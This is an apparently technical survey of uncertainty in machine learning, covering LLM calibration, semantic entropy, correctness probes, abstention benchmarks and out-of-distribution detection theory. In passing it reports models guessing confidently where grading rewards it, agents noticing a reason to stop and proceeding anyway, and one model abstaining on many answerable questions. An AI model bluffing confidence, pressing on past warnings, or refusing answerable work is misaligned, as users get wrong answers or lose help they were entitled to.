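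Models' stated confidence is hard to take at face value. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on attributing answers to authors by age. For five of the six, stated confidence either was not a useful guide to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so the number mostly reflected which model had produced it. The task is unusual, and it may be especially hard for a model to judge its own accuracy on it.

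Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another distortion in six open models. They presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was on average 16 percentage points higher with P(True), and 27 points higher with verbal phrases, when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

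Recalibrating on labelled questions can help, but the distribution-shift problem seen in 2019 has returned in a new form. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) converted P(True) into calibrated probabilities and let a model answer only above a chosen threshold. When the probabilities were fitted on the test questions themselves and the threshold was 50%, this method clearly beat an instruction that allowed the model to reply "I abstain". Moon then fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, another collection that covers many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the method did worse than the instruction.

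Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, without asking the model how confident it is. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The method then calculates the entropy over the groups, using the same formula as for classes.

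Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

If all ten answers mean Canberra, the entropy is 0. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits in both cases, so grouping the answers by meaning makes the measure informative.

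Semantic entropy targets confabulation, in which a model without the relevant knowledge produces arbitrary answers that conflict from one sample to the next. Ten answers that all mean Sydney would also have a semantic entropy of 0, so the method misses consistent errors, just as an ensemble does when its members share an error. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, describes semantic entropy as a strong predictor of correctness but impractical for most deployments because each query needs several answers. Detectors that estimate the entropy from the model's internal state need less compute but don't predict correctness as well.

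### Reading correctness from internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers build one by labelling the model's answers as right or wrong and training the probe to tell them apart. The probe can use information that never appears in the model's text.

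Probes can work well within one kind of task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass its tests, before the model had written any code. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based only on prompt length. But a probe also learns from labels, so it may depend on its own training distribution as much as the model does.

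Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated versions of the same statements, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) recounts. Later work found that probes trained on a single task failed on others, and that training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a geometric reason by calculating, for each task, the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. This difference is a direction in activation space. In two of the three small models they compared, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were close to perpendicular. A direction from science questions helped on related exam subjects but not on misconceptions. This suggests that the models have no single internal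 marker of correctness that a probe could use for every task.

Some of the failures come from how researchers build the probes. If a model's right answers tend to be shorter, a probe can score well by measuring length and then fail on a dataset where length doesn't predict correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set designed to remove such shortcuts. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" to the end of each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's style nor the added word alone predicted the label. The probe had to combine the word with something in the activations related to correctness.

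Both probes were trained only on TriviaQA and tested on two other datasets without retraining. On Gemma-2-2b, the conventional probe scored an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA, while the new probe scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65. Across three models, the new probe did better in five of six transfer tests. The two probes also read activations at different points in the text, which may explain part of the difference. The models had only two or three billion parameters.

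These results count against the absolute version of the third premise, since the probes picked out wrong answers on datasets they were not trained on. They are weaker evidence that such a signal is reliable. An AUROC of 0.65 is closer to guessing than to perfect detection, and all three datasets contain short factual questions, so moving between them is a smaller shift than moving to a different kind of task.

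### What preference training does to calibration

A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model gave its favoured outputs too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated at this stage and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

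Later training usually worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but the ECE rose by 13.1 points, and by 15.8 points in the chat format that people normally use. The increase varied a lot between models, with the ECE going from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 (70B) and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 (4B).

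Instruction tuning combines demonstrations with preference comparisons, so these figures don't show how much of the effect is due to preferences. Moon's experiment separates the two, using four families of small open models whose developers released a version after each training stage. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy, was 9.3 points higher after preference training than after training on demonstrations alone (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1). The four training recipes are related, and their preference data come in effect from two sources, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

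The reward model is one likely cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. A model trained against such scores learns to sound sure. This error comes from human judgements and the imitation of them, and collecting more of the same judgements wouldn't remove it.

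Replacing human raters with automatic checks doesn't prevent overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers also made models more overconfident, and the models it tested already had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 on such problems. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as an answer based on solid knowledge.

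The remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. One such reward uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives the lowest average penalty, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while always stating 100% gives 0.30. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models trained with rewards of this type were well calibrated, while those rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a preparatory stage that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks. So the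 loss of calibration results from what developers choose to reward, and they can reverse much of it.

### Why models guess

Even a well-calibrated model can give wrong answers in confident prose. Kalai and colleagues show this with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a birthday that wasn't in its training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, then outputs one of them in a sentence that doesn't show this uncertainty. A finished product can avoid such errors. For example, a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make them.

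Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive later training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. Developers select training methods by these scores, which favours methods that lead models to guess.

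They propose to state a penalty for errors in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. Answering at 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while answering at 70% confidence loses 0.2.

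In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to show how accuracy scoring discourages abstention. Each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in every model but also lost some right ones, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to reject the method. When the prompt stated a confidence threshold for answering, the models abstained more at higher thresholds. But Moon points out that at 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

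The smaller models that Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold. Adding the line that permitted "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold, and they still barely responded. The models had learned that they could abstain, but not when abstaining was the better choice.

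Some benchmarks now penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. About 12% must therefore be wrong, which is more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that proportion is 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B manages 8%, so a low proportion doesn't require much knowledge.

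### Recognising questions without an answer

Some questions have no good answer however much a model knows, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the owner hasn't mentioned it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing details, false premises and unknown answers. For some mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted the background information and kept only the final question. A reply counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the replies, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people checked.

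Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning did worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, including on mathematics. They often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to express it. In these cases, training has not connected the internal signal to the reply.

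Preference training had a more favourable effect on abstention than on calibration. In one family of models with public intermediate versions, abstention mostly improved through the demonstration and preference stages, except on questions with missing context, but fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. An instruction describing when to abstain also raised abstention without making the models much more likely to refuse answerable questions.

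The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but agents built on newer models also notice reasons to stop and then continue. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks where the agent could discover a reason to stop while working. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly abstained in 79% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 49%. The most common failure in every model was to notice the warning and proceed anyway, which happened in 18% to 34% of runs. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for a robot. Six models abstained on average in 41% of cases where the named object was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning again meant less abstention.

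The latest models can abstain much more reliably, but sometimes do so too readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks agents about satellite pictures, and some of its questions lack the evidence needed for an answer. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs on those questions. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of runs on a set of answerable questions about recognising what a picture shows, mostly without opening an image. On the harder questions in that set, which needed a map, it abstained in 59% of runs and was right in 98% of the rest, while GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8% and was right in 78% of the rest. Per 100 runs on these harder questions, GPT-6 Astra gave about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one, and GPT-6 Sol about 72 right and 20 wrong. Which is better depends on how harmful an error would be and whether someone can take the cases the model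 declines.

A model can also abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was listed, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only good choice. Abstention rose by 5 percentage points on average, and for six of the eight models the rise was too small to rule out chance.

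## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers

A system that answers some cases and hands back the rest needs a rule for which to hand back. It could pick the inputs that look unlike its training data (OOD detection) or the answers that are probably wrong (error detection). Suppose the pet classifier sorts 1,000 photographs, of which 800 show pets indoors by day, as in training, and 200 come from the night camera.

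| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (day) | 760 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar input (night) | 140 | 60 |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 200 night photographs and no others, so its AUROC is 1. As an error detector, it catches only 60 of the 100 mistakes and also flags 140 correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. Discarding every flagged answer would remove a fifth of the answers and still leave an error rate of 5%, down from 10%.

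The size of this gap depends on the type of shift. Under semantic shift, as with the fox, every answer is wrong, so detecting an unfamiliar input also detects an error. A robust classifier gets most unfamiliar inputs right under covariate shift, and the better it generalises, the more correct answers an OOD detector rejects.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, complain that research on OOD detection mixes up the two tasks. The stated purpose of most papers is to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether the method can tell one dataset from another. Under covariate shift, it isn't clear what should count as an outlier. If a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown a photograph of a breed of ape that was missing from its training set, people can reasonably disagree about whether the photograph is an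 outlier, but it is much clearer whether the classifier's answer is right.

### Three scores

Most detectors calculate one number per input and flag the input when the number falls below a threshold. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its own answer:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k\, p(y = k \mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class, to detect both wrong answers and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They found that both tend to get lower values than right answers to familiar inputs. The values themselves are misleading, though, because the model is often highly confident in its wrong answers too. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,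 and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as still hard to beat.

Softmax discards some information. If the scores for cat and dog are 2.0 and 0.5, the confidence in cat is 0.82. If both scores drop by 5, to −3.0 and −4.5, the confidence is still 0.82, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level:

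$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$, and $T$ is a temperature, often 1. The energy score is 2.20 for the first pair of scores and −2.80 for the second. It helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they tend to get low scores for every class.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the class scores and uses the network's features, the list of numbers in the last layer before the class scores. An engineer calculates the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the features spread around those averages. For a new input with features $z$,

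$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The score is low when the input is far from every class, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives distance more weight in directions where training examples vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the nearest class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. An input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, because hardly any training examples lie that far from their class average in that direction.

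### Coverage and risk

In selective classification, the system answers the cases that score above a detector's threshold and declines the others. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a classifier labels five photographs, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Photographs answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
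|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

A higher threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, but here the risk rises when the classifier goes from four answers to three. The average risk over all the thresholds, called the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), is 19.7%. If the classifier had been least confident about its two wrong answers, the AURC would have been 13%, the lowest possible for a classifier that gets two of five photographs wrong.

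Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC over the AUROC because some methods change the classifier as well as the ranking of its answers. A method that caused extra mistakes, all easy to spot, could raise the AUROC for errors while making the system worse. They found that the two measures disagreed on two benchmarks where ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to predict whether the answer is right, had ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower on both benchmarks.

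The system's owner also has to choose a threshold, normally one that gives an acceptable risk on labelled examples from the training distribution. After a shift, the same threshold can give different coverage and risk. The owner will see the change in coverage, because the system declines more or fewer cases, but needs new labels to measure the change in risk.

### Which scores catch the errors

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from four research communities on wildlife camera photographs, tissue slides and several standard image collections. The shifts included blur and other corruptions, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range.

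Their results for the vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of image network, show that a specialised score can do slightly better than the softmax probability in one test and much worse in another. When a ViT trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was given pictures of new classes from CIFAR-10, the AURC was 21.9% with the Mahalanobis distance and 23.8% with softmax. In the other test, the ViT learned broad groups of classes with one class missing from each group. On pictures of the missing classes, the AURC was 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.0% with softmax. The ViT could still classify these pictures correctly because they belonged to groups it had learned, so a score that responded to their novelty predicted its mistakes poorly.

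Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence because of a rounding error. A ViT's confidence is often so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, so those answers can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, extended the comparison to 22 scores and sorted the unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the training data. Scores based on class probabilities were again best at finding mistakes on familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, the best score depended on the network and the shift. In convolutional networks, an older design, energy and similar scores did best on nearby datasets, while scores based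 on the geometry of the features did better on distant ones. In ViTs, the best scores mostly measured how badly a simplified description of the training features fitted the new input. The study tested OOD detection and error detection separately, and compared unfamiliar inputs only with familiar ones that the classifier got right, so it did not measure how well any score does both at once.

An engineer who doesn't know what shift is coming therefore can't look up the best detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict it from the trained network alone, using measurements such as how tightly the features of each class cluster. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and used it to shortlist detectors for another. The best detector on the shortlist had a 55% to 80% smaller performance gap to the best available detector than the strongest fixed choice did. On ImageNet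 models and fine-tuned ViTs, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. A distance score measures whether an input produces unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the model's prediction is uncertain among its known classes. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and training doesn't require a classifier to learn what it would need to estimate that probability.

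They illustrate this with a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which reached 95% accuracy. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and when they showed the network dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

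Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by building an "oracle" for four networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ImageNet pictures and OOD pictures, which a real detector never sees in advance. Its score on held-out pictures estimates the best that a linear detector using those features could do. On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

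Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they also use features irrelevant to the shift. When the researchers kept only the feature combinations that worked best for a given OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one dataset worsened detection on others, so an engineer would have to know the shift before choosing them.

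Softmax scores can wrongly flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the model reasonably splits its probability among several labels, and the scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, received scores about as high as familiar pictures did. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

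How damaging these failures are depends on whether the detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. If it is meant to catch wrong answers, flagging a picture with several objects is reasonable, because the classifier may well choose the wrong one. Missing unfamiliar inputs may also matter less for this purpose, as in one of Li and colleagues' language examples. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a detector based on its confidence missed over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so many of those confident answers could be right. The dogs are a problem for both purposes, because every answer the aeroplane, cat and truck classifier gives for a dog is wrong.

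### The proposed remedies

Li and colleagues also tested the usual ways of improving detection, including ensembles and related methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, all the members of an ensemble would settle on the same parameters, and their disagreement about dogs could vanish even though none of them had been trained on dogs. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar. In an experiment with an approximate Bayesian method, detection got worse as the training set grew. Jaeger and colleagues had similarly found that measures of epistemic uncertainty had no particular advantage on new classes, where in theory they should do best.

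Outlier exposure adds unrelated pictures to the training data and trains the model to give every class equal probability on them. It improved detection on most of the new-class benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, because training a model to have low confidence on a wide range of unusual pictures also lowers its confidence on unusual pictures of the classes it was trained to recognize.

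A related remedy is to add a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The approach works if people can list in advance the kinds of thing that will turn up, which they can't do for driving, for instance.

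Larger models trained on more varied data learn more of the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs, but the improvement is slow. The oracle's error was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2 model on a difficult set of images that resemble ImageNet's but belong to none of its classes. The best practical detector performed much worse than the oracle.

Generative models seem more promising, because they learn how probable an input is and need no classes at all. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is OOD depends on a ratio:

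$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A generative model estimates only the denominator, which is the probability density of familiar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same score, and separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, scores larger numbers as more unfamiliar and gets 0.92. Li and colleagues observed the same effect with features of ImageNet pictures. Making a statistical model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar data.

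Jaziri and colleagues cite this critique and agree with much of it, but they put more of the blame on the use of a single number. They prove that, for almost any single score, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data, so no test based on that score can tell them apart. Their detector uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It produces a list of numbers for each picture by comparing the picture before and after noise removal, using several measures at several noise levels. The detector matched or beat existing methods at OOD detection and could also identify the type of shift. This is useful because a noisy picture may only need cleaning, while a new kind of animal is a reason to retrain.

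### When detection is possible at all

Mathematical results on this question predate the dispute. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call OOD detection learnable for a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given only familiar labelled examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error rate with enough examples. The same rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the set.

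OOD detection is provably not learnable if one algorithm must work in every possible situation, because the distributions can overlap, meaning that some inputs could have come from either one. Suppose the training set contains dogs but no foxes, and some blurred photographs could equally well show either animal. If foxes are rare, the best rule accepts these photographs as dogs, and if foxes are common, it flags them. The training set contains no information about how often foxes will appear, so no algorithm can choose the right rule in both cases.

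Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, as long as the detector has limited flexibility, which is normally true of a neural network of a fixed size. For fully connected networks, they prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{3072}$ possible values, so the theorem guarantees little for any training set that people could collect. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they prove similar limits when the goal is a high AUROC. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so not knowing their frequency can't be the only obstacle.

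Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in some restricted settings. If there are finitely many possible training distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can perform nearly optimally on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. It is also learnable, under suitable conditions, if a gap of some minimum size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

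Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed differ from one situation to another. They disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that, even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. It is learnable when there is a gap between them. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the space of familiar inputs.

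Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmarks tend to have such gaps. But the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart in photographs, yet they overlapped in the features of the network whose training had never required it to distinguish them. The third premise of the argument against self-correction is therefore correct if it means that no internal signal is guaranteed to mark every kind of unfamiliar input. The theorems do not rule out signals that work on particular shifts, and experiments have found many.

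### Estimating the error rate without new labels

An owner who can't tell which answers are wrong may still want to know how many are. If the system could calculate its error rate on new photographs from the photographs alone, it could shut itself down when the rate got too high.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method of estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data works for every type of distribution shift (Corollary 1). This follows from Proposition 1, which supposes that an engineer knows the training distribution $P(X, Y)$ and the new distribution of inputs $P(X)$ perfectly. With no assumptions about the classifier, the engineer can determine its accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possibility for the new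 $P(Y \mid X)$.

For example, suppose inputs come in two types, A and B, which are equally common in training. The label is 1 for 90% of A and 30% of B. The model predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, so it is wrong on 10% of A and 30% of B, or 20% of training inputs overall. In use, 70% of inputs are A.

If this is covariate shift, each type keeps its labels, so the error rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 16%.

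If it is label shift, the mix of types within each label stays the same instead. In training, 60% of the labels were 1, and type A made up 75% of the inputs with label 1 and 12.5% of those with label 0. For A to reach 70% overall, the share $q$ of inputs with label 1 must satisfy

$$0.75\,q + 0.125\,(1 - q) = 0.7,$$

which gives $q = 0.92$. The model errs when the label is 1 and the type is B, which happens 0.92 × 0.25 = 23% of the time, and when the label is 0 and the type is A, which happens 0.08 × 0.125 = 1% of the time. The error rate is 24%.

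| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A with label 1 | 90% | 98.6% |
| Share of B with label 1 | 30% | 76.7% |
| Error rate of the model | 16% | 24% |
| Error rate if it answered 1 on B as well | 28% | 8% |

The unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases, so the owner cannot use them to calculate which error rate is the true one. The same ambiguity affects repair. As the last row shows, changing the answer on B would remove two-thirds of the errors under label shift but add many under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues make the general point that finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

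Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) consider a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Over two years, the share who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but those who leave in a given state resemble those who left before. Here the labels and one feature, the state, shift together. If the remaining features differ enough between customers who leave and customers who stay, the unlabelled data are enough to determine the model's new error rate. The paper's method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% on real data with natural shifts, but someone still has to judge that the shift is of this kind.

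### Why the estimates often work

Despite the impossibility result, simple estimates are often quite accurate, because the shifts that people study are far from arbitrary. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled day photographs wrong. An engineer finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of those photographs fall below, say 75%. If 230 of 1,000 unlabelled night photographs fall below 75%, the estimated error rate at night is 23%. The method assumes only that the number of photographs below the threshold stays roughly equal to the number of wrong answers, not that those particular 230 answers are wrong. On a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

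The method fails when errors increase but confidence does not fall. If a network that never learned about dogs mistakes them for cats with the same confidence it has about real cats, the estimated error rate will hardly change, even though every answer about a dog is wrong. In the example with types A and B, the method gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, models' scores on the new pictures rose in step with their scores on the old ones. Miller and colleagues (2021) found similar straight-line relationships, which they called "accuracy on the line", for many models and shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for slides of tissue from different hospitals. The position of the line differs from shift to shift, so someone must first label enough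 new data to draw it from a few models. Another model's ordinary test score can then be used to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

Baek and colleagues (2022) found a way to draw the line without labels, which they called "agreement-on-the-line". They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 84% and 68%. Each point lost on familiar inputs then goes with two points lost on new ones, so a network with 92% accuracy on familiar inputs should get about 84% on the new ones. (The actual method first rescales the percentages.)

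This pattern is an observation about neural networks, not a theorem, and other types of classifier don't generally show it. It fails if the networks share their mistakes, because they then agree even when they are wrong. For example, two networks that both answer 1 on A and 0 on B agree on every input, whether their error rate is 16% or 24%.

A few labels from the new distribution can resolve questions that unlabelled data cannot. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, work out when a learner needs such labels to choose which features to rely on. Sometimes the training labels already rule out the wrong features. Sometimes the wrong features fit the training labels perfectly, but the new inputs look nothing like the training data on those features, so the learner can reject those features without new labels. When the wrong features pass both tests, the learner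 needs labels from the new distribution, though a modest number may be enough. In the example, an owner who labelled 50 inputs of type B would expect about 15 to have label 1 under covariate shift and about 38 under label shift.

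## Rules that human labels do not tell apart

Two rules can agree with every label in a training set and give different answers on new inputs. Suppose that in the pet classifier's training photographs, every cat sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass. One possible rule classifies by the animal and another by the background.

| Photograph | Label | Answer by animal | Answer by background |
|---|---|---|---|
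| Cat on a sofa | cat | cat | cat |
| Dog on grass | dog | dog | dog |
| Dog on a sofa | none collected | dog | cat |
| Cat on grass | none collected | cat | dog |

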